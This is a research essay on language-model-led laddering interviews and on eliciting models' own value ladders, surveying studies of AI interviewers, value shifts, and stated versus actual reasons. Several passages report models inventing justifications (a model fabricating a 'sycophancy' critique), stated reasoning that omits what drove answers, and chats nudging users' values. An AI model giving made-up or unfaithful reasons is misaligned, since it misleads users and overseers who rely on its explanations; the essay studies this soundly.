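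## Having a language model conduct the interview

To draw separate maps for relatives and residents, a design team has to interview enough people in each group, and at about an hour per interview, few teams will pay for that. A language model can conduct the interviews by text chat. It can interview hundreds of people at once, nobody has to transcribe anything, and unlike a printed form, it can follow up on vague answers to clarify what they mean. If this works, researchers can combine the probing of soft laddering with the sample sizes of hard laddering.

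Laddering chatbots have been around for some years. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022) announces an evaluation of Ladderbot, by Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche, and reports that people who used it gave twice as many answers and that their answers were about 30% longer. The announcement doesn't state what Ladderbot was compared with.

Today's models are also fluent, so there is a risk that respondents will accept answers the model suggests. If a man says that a wine cooler relaxes him, the model may reply that this must help him to be there for his family, and he may agree because it sounds right. Human interviewers suggest answers too, but when one model conducts every interview, its tendencies affect the whole sample and there is no second interviewer to compare it with.

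Using a model also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same interviewer. During the study in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), the provider withdrew the interviewing model, so a newer one interviewed the second group of participants. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues avoided this by running a small open model on their own server, which also kept the transcripts private. On the first day, the model repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI-led interviews and revised the program.

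### How much freedom the model gets

The designer uses the prompt to instruct the model how to behave. Guven and colleagues gave their program the same guidelines they gave their human interviewers, such as asking one question at a time, not judging, and avoiding leading questions. A model can break any of these rules, so the designer also has to decide which questions the model may write.

Welch, Lahnala and colleagues (2025), in *ISCA*, describe an interviewing program that deliberately avoids language models. It asks everyone the same main questions and adds a prewritten follow-up when an answer meets a condition, for example when words about health clearly outnumber those from any other category. If somebody types fewer than 100 characters or takes less than 15 seconds, the program can ask them to say a little more. It does so only once per conversation, because people found repeated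 requests frustrating and lost interest.

Guven and colleagues also fix the main questions, but their model writes the follow-ups and, as a separate task, checks whether an earlier answer has already covered the next question. Su and colleagues leave much more to the model. It writes new wording for the ten main questions for each person, with one question for each of ten areas of psychology. It then writes three to five follow-ups about whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent or emotional in the answers.

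Laddering needs less freedom than this, because the next question is nearly always the same. A model is useful mainly for noticing when asking "why" won't work, for instance after an answer like "it's just nice".

### LadderTeam

*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that uses two language models, an interviewer and a judge, to conduct laddering interviews about wireframes, which are rough sketches of software screens. When a person makes a vague remark about a screen, such as "Something feels off", a human facilitator picks out the vague phrase, and the interviewer model turns it into a multiple-choice question with four possible meanings. The program stores the chosen meaning for the rest of the session to keep the questions on the subject.

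The probing then runs in a loop. A model labels each answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value. Ordinary code checks whether the ladder is complete, which requires at least one entry of each kind, a consequence before the value, and a depth of at least three. The code also breaks off the interview if the answers stall or become circular. Otherwise, the judge rates the last question and answer and can prescribe a tactic, and the interviewer writes the next question. A memory holds up to 20 turns of the conversation and gives older turns less weight.

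A human coder who mistakes a consequence for a value can correct the entry later. But if a program makes that mistake while labelling answers during the interview, it may stop asking questions too early, and correcting the label afterwards won't supply the missing answers.

Aithal and colleagues tested the program mostly on two scripted respondents, one reluctant and one terse. Both repeated themselves or became dismissive unless the question built on what they had just said. In 216 interviews with four interviewing models, the program marked 214 ladders (99.1%) as complete, but only 175 interviews (81.0%) reached the final answer in the script, so at least 39 ladders were marked complete too early. Questions modelled on Gutman's chains did best, reaching the final answer in 64 of 72 interviews. The "five whys", a technique for tracing a problem to its root cause, reached it in only 52 of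 72, because the models often mistook a brief answer for the root cause.

Scripted respondents make it easy to compare interviewers, but unlike people, they can't get annoyed, invent a reason or agree out of politeness. The earlier trial run had seven simulated users and only one human. The judge rated every interview as staying on the subject, but nobody has yet checked its ratings against those of human experts.

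LadderTeam also defines "value" differently, as a requirement that developers can implement. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that a table doesn't show the right data. The ladder goes from that complaint to adding height, weight and body mass index, and then to meeting the care targets needed for billing. The program's rules would let the ladder end at the added columns. That suits a team fixing a screen, but it means LadderTeam clarifies complaints and doesn't look for terminal values.

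The multiple-choice step would do more harm in an interview about values than in one about software. A software user can look at the screen again to check which of four complaints she meant, but the partygoer in the wine-cooler interviews had no reason already in mind to compare the options with. If a program had offered him health, self-control, saving money and belonging, he would probably have picked one, and nobody could have told whether it had ever mattered to him.

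### Comparing AI-led and human-led interviews

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to chat with either their program or one of two human interviewers, who typed questions from the next room. The students knew whether they were chatting with the program or a person. Each interview was about a time when the student had needed help with their studies. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

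The two kinds of interview took about the same time, but the program asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software and reports the same experiment, attributes the difference to the time the human interviewers needed to formulate their questions. The program's advantage might therefore shrink if the interviewers could speak instead of type.

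The additional text was no more specific. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to the human interviewers averaged 3.8 for specificity and answers to the program averaged 3.5. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is so small that Guven and colleagues can't rule out a real gap of up to three quarters of a point. The two raters gave the same score only 53% of the time.

It isn't clear that more questions are better in laddering, since each "why" adds to the pressure to come up with an answer. Only students who talked to the program pressed the button to skip a question, 22 times in all. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, in which case a model could be the better interviewer when the questions become personal. They may also have skipped questions because the program asked too much.

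*MimiTalk* (2025) compares human-led and AI-led interviews with academics about using AI in research. The human-led interviews brought out differences between disciplines and distrust from particular bad experiences. The AI-led interviews produced more systematic themes. This was a comparison of cases, so the interviewees may also have differed. Laddering researchers still have reason to be wary of systematic answers, because the questions alone can produce them.

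### Conversations that shift people's values

A model can influence what people say they value without recommending anything. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas and wrote advice for the people who had posted them. One dilemma was about taking a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After writing each piece of advice, they filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire.

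The 200 participants considered the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 of them chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The models' prompt didn't include any specific values, and it included an instruction not to recommend a decision.

Right after the chat, participants gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and care for others. Compared with the readers, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th–70th percentile. By the third dilemma, a few minutes later, no reliable difference remained.

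These results don't establish that asking people why has this effect. Every chat opened with a scripted request for the main things worth weighing, so the model supplied considerations, which a laddering interviewer shouldn't do. Chatting also took almost four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The dilemmas were also other people's, so it is unclear what would happen with the participants' own.

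Even so, the direction of the shift is awkward for laddering because most of it came from self-enhancement, Schwartz's group of values that includes achievement, and accomplishment is already a common value at the top of ladders. A survey taken straight after a chat with a model could seem to confirm a ladder when the conversation had influenced both. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values beforehand, independently or after a delay.

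Participants also picked up the model's language. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own chat than with somebody else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. So a coder can't assume that a word in a ladder is the respondent's own. Asking people what they thought of the assistant wouldn't identify the affected interviews, because participants' ratings of it didn't predict how far they shifted.

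### Agreeing with the model's account

A researcher could show respondents what the model has inferred and ask whether it is right. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react to this. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a chatbot that behaved like a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. A model then read the chats, predicted each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and explained every prediction.

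By the end, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI can understand human values. The model's answers were less impressive. They matched the person's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, compared with 44% for two random answers on a six-point scale. When participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, 15 preferred their own.

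Participants sometimes found the model's explanations more convincing than they should have. One man had rated his country's security as important to him. The model rated it as unimportant because he had never brought it up in the chats, and after reading this explanation he agreed that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Others resisted, including a participant who called the reasoning "super forced" when the model treated his cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

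But the model was sometimes right to disagree. One woman realised she had misread several survey questions, and another believed she habitually chose the middle of a scale. The researcher sees only that the person agrees, whether the model has corrected a mistake or talked them out of a true answer. Yun and colleagues suggest that such systems should also give reasons against their conclusions, show how uncertain those conclusions are, and link to the messages they are based on.

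### What an hour of interviewing failed to predict

A stricter check is whether the interview helps predict something it didn't ask about. Su and colleagues cite earlier work by Joon Sung Park and others, in which models given the transcript of a two-hour interview reproduced people's survey answers well, relative to how consistently those people answered the same survey twice. Su and colleagues tested decisions instead of survey answers.

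In the study, 46 adults typed their answers to the interview described above, which took about an hour. They then responded to 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, including everyday versions of the trolley problem and choices about sharing money. GPT-5 predicted each person's answers to the dilemmas from different parts of the transcript.

| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
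| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| The same, plus the adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

No part of the interview reliably made predictions more accurate than the uninformed model's or than always choosing the most common answer, and the margins of error allow for an improvement of at most about three percentage points. Adaptive follow-ups did about as well as four fixed questions that were the same for everyone. Among the 26 people who answered both, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The comparison is imperfect because people answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas and wrote somewhat less.

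To find out what had gone wrong, Su and colleagues had a model from another company examine the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 single-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. This model had been given the right answers, which can distort such a search, so a second audit used only the transcripts and questions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases. In those cases, the option best supported by the evidence was the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right 48% of the time. Models did all the labelling and no human checked it, although a second model reached similar conclusions.

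The transcripts did contain information about personality. GPT-5 could name the Myers-Briggs type of 33% of people in two guesses without the follow-ups, and 54% with them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not how they make decisions.

The interviewer asked for stories about people's lives, so this did not test laddering, which starts from a particular preference and asks for the reasons behind it. When Arentze and colleagues interviewed students about the specific shopping trip they were planning, the answers did improve predictions of how they would travel. Some of the errors in predicting answers to the dilemmas may also be unavoidable, since people might answer the same dilemma differently on another day.

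The study casts doubt on using the top of a ladder to predict other decisions. "Belonging" and "accomplishment" are general descriptions of a person, much like those in the transcripts. If a man's ladder about wine coolers ends in belonging, we shouldn't expect that to predict whether he would turn down a job in another city. The lower entries are more promising because they tend to concern a particular situation, such as not wanting to get drunk at a long party.

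It also gives no evidence that more probing would have solved the problem. Longer transcripts contained relevant evidence more often but didn't make people easier to predict. Even the fixed follow-ups, which included questions about a forced compromise and about breaking a rule, didn't help. Su and colleagues think questions have to be even closer to the decision being predicted, and ask what people did in the past instead of what they consider ideal.

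### Interviews meant to guide AI systems

Some researchers use such interviews to decide how an AI system should behave. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot wrote down a value for each person as a short list of things to pay attention to in that situation. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser for the situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

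The result looks like a hierarchical value map, but a line from A to B means that people consider B wiser than A, not that A helps bring about B. Disagreement is easier to see because participants vote on the links directly.

Tying each value to a situation fits Su and colleagues' recommendation, and about 89% of the participants felt that the process had represented them well. But people can accept a chatbot's polished wording, as the man who changed his mind about his country's security did, and still feel well represented.

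Researchers have also since tested whether a model can learn one user's preferences from an interview. Su and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and others found no significant gain from such interviews on moral questions. They advise against letting an AI agent make value-laden choices for someone based on an interview unless it checks with the person first.

### A protocol for laddering with a model

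A researcher who wants to use a model should have it only pick the next probe from a list, rather than hold a conversation. The researcher writes about ten probes in advance, such as "Why is that important to you?", "What would happen without it?" and "What happened the last time?" Ordinary code then adds the respondent's last answer, word for word, to the chosen probe and sends the question. The results from Su and colleagues don't suggest that freely written follow-ups would do better. Randomly assigning half of the respondents to each of two models would let the researcher compare interviewers again.

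With this set-up the model can't suggest a value, as long as the probes don't contain one. The interview should not include multiple-choice questions about reasons or friendly summaries such as "so this is about belonging". "No particular reason" counts as an answer and ends the ladder. The skip button also ends it, and the program records which one the respondent used. She decides when she has nothing to add, however the model would label her last answer. If the study includes a value survey, she fills it in before the interview or some days later.

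The program then shows her the ladder in her own words, without an explanation that could persuade her to accept it, and she can delete, reword or reorder the entries. To test how carefully respondents check, the program adds one entry from a stranger's ladder and tells them that one entry isn't theirs. If many respondents can't find it, their approval of the other entries is weak evidence that those entries are accurate. Coding comes afterwards, and each code needs a verbatim quotation that a program can find in the transcript, a rule that Su and colleagues used in their audits.

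In the final step, respondents make a set of choices that neither the interviewing model nor the coder sees. A separate model predicts each respondent's choices from the corrected ladder. The researcher compares its accuracy with that of always predicting the most common answer, and with that of the same model without the ladder. If 60% of respondents choose the thick yoghurt, predicting "thick" for everyone is right 60% of the time, so the ladders have added nothing if predictions based on them are no more accurate.

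Some of the choices should involve the product discussed in the interview and others something unrelated, because a ladder may predict the first kind but not the second. The researcher can also repeat the predictions with the top entries of the ladder removed. If accuracy stays the same, the answers to the last few why-questions didn't help predict what people choose.

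## Asking a language model why

A language model can also be the respondent. Suppose a researcher shows a model two draft replies to a user's question. The model picks the shorter one, and the researcher asks why that matters until the model has nothing to add. It might give this ladder, which is invented:

short reply → reader finds the answer quickly → reader can act on it → reader's wellbeing

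This looks like a human ladder, but it is less clear what it is evidence of. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found programs in which a model asks the why-questions, such as the one by Aithal and colleagues, but no study in which a model answers a series of them. Such studies may exist elsewhere. For now, reasons to believe or doubt a model's ladder have to be inferred from related work on models' values, preferences and explanations.

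### Three ways to read the answers

The model may be repeating a description of itself that it learned in training. Developers train a model to behave the way they want, and some publish the documents they use. A model trained to be "helpful, honest and harmless" may put honesty at the top of a ladder because it learned to describe itself that way.

A model may also be imitating human reasons. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that models can reproduce people's stated intentions to buy a product, but only when the prompt tells the model to answer as a person with particular demographic characteristics. If told to answer as a young woman who watches her weight, a model could probably also produce a ladder from flavoured chips to self-esteem. A marketer might find that ladder useful, but it would be evidence about how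 people talk about snacks rather than what the model values.

The third possibility is that the considerations in the ladder influence the model's output. In that case, changing a consideration should change the choice. For example, if the user mentions having all afternoon to read, the model's preference for the short reply should weaken.

More than one of these can be true of the same ladder. Training that teaches a model to call itself honest may also make it more honest, so a reason it recites can still be correct.

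*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends language models against the complaint that they can't explain themselves. A model asked to explain an answer gives a justification, meaning reasons that would make the answer sensible if they were true, rather than a report of the computations that produced it. The paper argues that a justification is usually what people want when they ask "why did you say that?", and that people can't observe the workings of their own brains either. This is a good defense when a user wants to check some advice. It doesn't help much with laddering, because Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers also gave reasons that would have made their choice sensible if true.

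### Values that models express without being asked

One way to avoid relying on a model's self-description is to look at what it does when nobody asks about its values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for interpretation and not just facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each reply, counting any normative consideration that seemed to guide the reply, whether or not Claude had stated it. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

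This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the conversations. Many values depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "human agency" was typical of discussions about the ethics of technology.

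Most of the common values are ways of behaving, which Rokeach would have called instrumental. The study can show that Claude's replies tend to be thorough, but not what thoroughness is meant to achieve, which a laddering interview might show. The labels also call for some caution, because Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's model and used that same model to help. Human reviewers approved 98.8% of the labels they checked, but approving a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one independently.

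In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft, test and adopt new versions until it declared it was finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was told to make itself happier, and in others it was told to make itself better. Each model completed three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

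Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of the nine runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold, appearing in four of GPT-4o's nine runs. GPT-4o rarely used the words "honest" or "truth", and honesty met the threshold only because Stroganov put accuracy and transparency under the same heading.

These look like the stock values of language models. Nearly any choice between two replies can be traced up to clarity or honesty, just as nearly any purchase can be traced up to self-esteem. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's finished prompts resembled its own direct answers more than any other model's, so the rewriting mostly brought out descriptions the models would have given anyway.

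The descriptions also revealed little about behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o wrote 101 versions of its prompt and kept the shared value words throughout. Stroganov checked 20 of GPT-4o's changes by having a model compare unlabelled answers written under the old and new prompts. In all 20 cases, the verdict flipped when the order of the answers was reversed.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

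*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared a model's stated values with the values in its advice. The study used 4,941 requests for advice, with every explicit mention of a value removed. For each request, the model first indicated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. In separate tasks, it wrote the advice either directly or after four steps of reasoning. A second model then identified which values the advice encouraged.

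They ran the full set on GPT-4o and 500 of the requests on all four models below. A score of 1 means the advice always matched the stated values.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice written straight away | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.442 |
| Advice written after reasoning | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Random labels | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.284 | 0.302 |

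All four models beat random labels by a modest margin, but the match was slightly worse for three of them when they reasoned first. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice, while security usually appeared in both. The reasons in a ladder could likewise be relevant to the choice but have no influence on it.

The gap between what models say and what they advise is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The score (macro-F1) gives the three labels equal weight, however rare they are. Suppose a model says that benevolence should be encouraged in 96 of 100 cases, neutral in two and discouraged in two. If its advice encourages benevolence in 90 cases and is neutral in ten, and none of those ten are among the four exceptions, its statements and advice agree in 86% of cases, but the score is only 0.31. The researchers also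 counted a value that the advice didn't mention as neutral, although advice about a safe choice may not need to mention safety. And the judging model agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62). The scoring is less likely to explain the drop after reasoning, because both kinds of advice were scored the same way, but the drop is small.

### What happens when values conflict

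In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, give up one value for another, which a laddering interview never requires. Each model first answered Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, then responded to dilemmas built on twelve pairs of opposed values. In one dilemma, which sets power against universalism, an upstream country wants to secure its regional dominance by building a dam that would ruin its neighbours' rivers.

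Benevolence and tradition had higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity and power had lower priority for nine and universalism for eight. Because a ladder ends in abstract words, its results may resemble the questionnaire's more than the dilemmas'. If so, laddering would overstate how much a model's choices depend on universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare.

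A persona moved the results much further. When the prompt told a model to argue as a stakeholder on one side, its expression of the value favoured by that side averaged 2.46 points higher, on a six-point scale, than when it argued for the other side. In another test, an instruction to treat one value as the supreme principle put that value first in all 20 cases, even when the value was power or pleasure. Both results show that models follow instructions, so a ladder from a model with a persona reflects the persona. A commercial chatbot may also have instructions that the researcher can't see.

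Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the same difference inside several open models. They collected replies to 26,334 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with an instruction to prioritise a given value. For each condition, they averaged the model's internal activity over the replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average for the replies that didn't. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it to the model's activity makes the model express the value more.

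The directions for uninstructed and instructed values overlapped but weren't the same. The part unique to uninstructed values was associated with more varied wording. The part unique to instructed values made the model more compliant in general, even on unrelated tasks such as translation. A ladder produced under instructions may therefore be a poor guide to a model's values without them, even if both ladders end at benevolence.

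Zhang and colleagues also measured something close to a demand effect. When they invited the models to criticise each value, six of the ten values, including achievement and tradition, received negative evaluations from all ten models, while self-direction and universalism never did. If a model doesn't criticise a value when invited to, that is better evidence that it holds the value than the value's appearance at the top of a ladder, though training could also have taught the model to defend it.

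### Whether the preferences form a ranking

Laddering assumes that there is a preference to explain. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models have preferences, because the models' forced choices between pairs of statements were consistent enough to fit a single scale of utility, and more so in larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this claim more strictly in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They call each set a "value ladder", though it doesn't involve asking the model why. If a model prefers one version of a statement to some alternative, it should also prefer any more attractive version to that alternative.

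The model chose between each version and each of 30 other statements 20 times. A set of seven versions passed against a given statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% passed. When the models compared two versions side by side, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which versions were better.

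Larger models were not always more consistent. GPT-5.4-Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74% against 59%) and without it (54% against 41%). Reasoning improved consistency in all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but reduced it in GLM-4.5.

The test is too strict in counting a single small dip as a failure. It is also too lenient, because a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate (80%) but whose choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Most models did tend to choose statements from higher-quality tiers more often, so they have rough preferences. Results were worst for statements about religion and personal freedom, so laddering on these subjects is the most likely to produce reasons for a preference that the model would reverse at the next question.

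### Reasons made on request

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) summarises three studies that checked models' stated reasons against what drove their answers. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the reasoning a model states can differ from the factors behind its answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that how much models rely on their written reasoning varies with the task and the size of the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and found that when a hint affected the answer, the models mentioned it less than half the time.

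Stroganov's transcripts include a clear case of an invented reason. Claude Opus 4.5 was testing a new version of its own prompt and asked the version under test what it would change. It replied that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times, which slightly overemphasized the idea. The word didn't appear at all, and when the tester pointed this out, the version under test admitted that it had made up the criticism. The admission is weak evidence because a model may agree with any correction, but anyone can check that the word is missing by searching the prompt.

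Other models gave impressive reasons for trivial changes. In one version, Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the change "a genuine step forward". A researcher can catch this by comparing the two prompts, but has nothing similar to compare when a model's stated reason for a short reply is the reader's wellbeing.

A model may also decline to say why. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 prompts that pressed them to reveal the reasoning behind an answer. GPT-5 answered the question but withheld its reasoning on 99 of them, and the other five models never did this. These prompts were more forceful than a plain "Why is that important to you?", but a researcher who ladders several models should expect some to stop for reasons other than having reached an end.

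### What is easier with a model than with a person

The upward question pushes a model's answers into a single chain, as it does a person's, and the model's earlier answers also influence the next one because they are still in its context. A researcher can remove this influence from a model, though not from a person, by asking about a single step in a new conversation. For example, the researcher can ask, "Someone wants a reader to find the answer quickly. Why is that important?" and check whether the model gives the same link without the rest of the ladder.

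A model also doesn't get tired or annoyed, so it can answer all 552 questions, which were too many for the software staff. Asking each question in a fresh conversation keeps the answer in one direction from influencing the answer in the other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) covers 106 models with 150,000 queries each and treats a model's values as a distribution of answers instead of a single profile.

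A thousand answers from one model still come from one respondent, and if the question is always the same, they mostly show how the model responds to that question. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that whether a model's values fit together as people's do depends on the prompt. Wording sometimes matters less. When Rakshit and colleagues varied the prompt for their three-way ratings, GPT-4o-mini's answers were 92% consistent, but the free-text answers in a ladder leave more room for variation.

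Researchers therefore need many wordings more than they need many repetitions. If a researcher uses $W$ wordings and asks each one $n$ times, the standard error of the share of ladders that end at, say, honesty is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Wn}}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true share varies between wordings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single answers to the same wording. Suppose the share averages 50% and varies by 15 points between wordings. With 5,000 ladders, five wordings asked 1,000 times each give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, while 100 wordings asked 50 times each give 1.6.

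### A design for laddering a model

The researcher could start with 60 pairs of replies or plans on varied subjects such as health, work and software. The model chooses from each pair twice, once with the options in each order, in separate conversations and without a persona. The researcher drops any pair where the choice changes with the order, because there is no preference to explain. For each remaining pair, the researcher opens a new conversation that contains only the pair and the choice, and asks why until the model gives no further reason. The instructions have to say that the model may answer that it has no further reason. Repeating this with 50 wordings of the why-question, some including "to you", would produce up to 3,000 ladders.

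For some additional ladders, the researcher edits the conversation so that the model appears to have chosen the option it rejected, a switch like the one in the jam experiment. Coders then try to tell these ladders from the rest.

The researcher then tests whether the ideas form a hierarchy. The 20 most common ideas make 190 pairs, and the researcher asks the model about each pair in both directions. For example, does finding the answer quickly help a reader to act on it, and does acting on an answer help a reader to find it quickly? The researcher then compares the number of mutual links with the number expected by chance, as van Rekom and Wierenga did. A few pairs with no plausible connection are included to check whether the model answers yes to everything.

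The pairs take 19,000 questions, again with 50 wordings. Adding about 15,000 for the ladders brings the total to about 34,000, less than a quarter of the number *Do LLMs Have Values?* used for each model.

The researcher then gives the model choices in which neighbouring reasons on a ladder conflict, and writes down the predictions beforehand, as with Anna's yoghurts. If a short reply matters because the reader can act on it, the model should prefer a longer reply that includes the phone number the reader needs. If finding the answer quickly matters for some other reason, the model should still prefer the short reply. The researcher can also grade the conflicts, as Ajayi and colleagues did, by making the longer reply more and more useful and checking that the model doesn't switch back to the short one after choosing the longer one. Each choice needs a new conversation, because a model with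 its ladder still in the conversation may choose to match it.

The predictions need to be tested against others that take less work to produce. One set comes from the developer's published description of how the model should behave, and another from the model's direct ratings of the same considerations. A third could use the method in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which has a model order arguments by its own value preferences and infers a ranking from where each value first appears. The results would bear on the three readings as follows.

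| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The ladders follow the developer's document and predict choices no better than the document does | Learned self-description, which may still be accurate |
| The model gives the same ladders when told to answer as an ordinary person, and they predict that person's choices better than its own | Imitation of human reasons |
| Ladders for the switched choices look the same as the others, and neither kind predicts anything | Reasons made on request |
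| The ladders predict new choices better than the cheaper methods, and a choice changes when its stated reason no longer applies | Considerations that steer the output |

With an open model, the researcher can also test a stated reason by changing the model's internals. Jalal-Kamali found a direction inside Llama linked to one way of responding. Adding it raised the rate of that response from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. A researcher could look for a direction that corresponds to the reason on a ladder, weaken it, and have the model choose between the two replies again. If the model still picks the short reply as often as before, that reason probably didn't lead to the choice, provided that the direction captures it.
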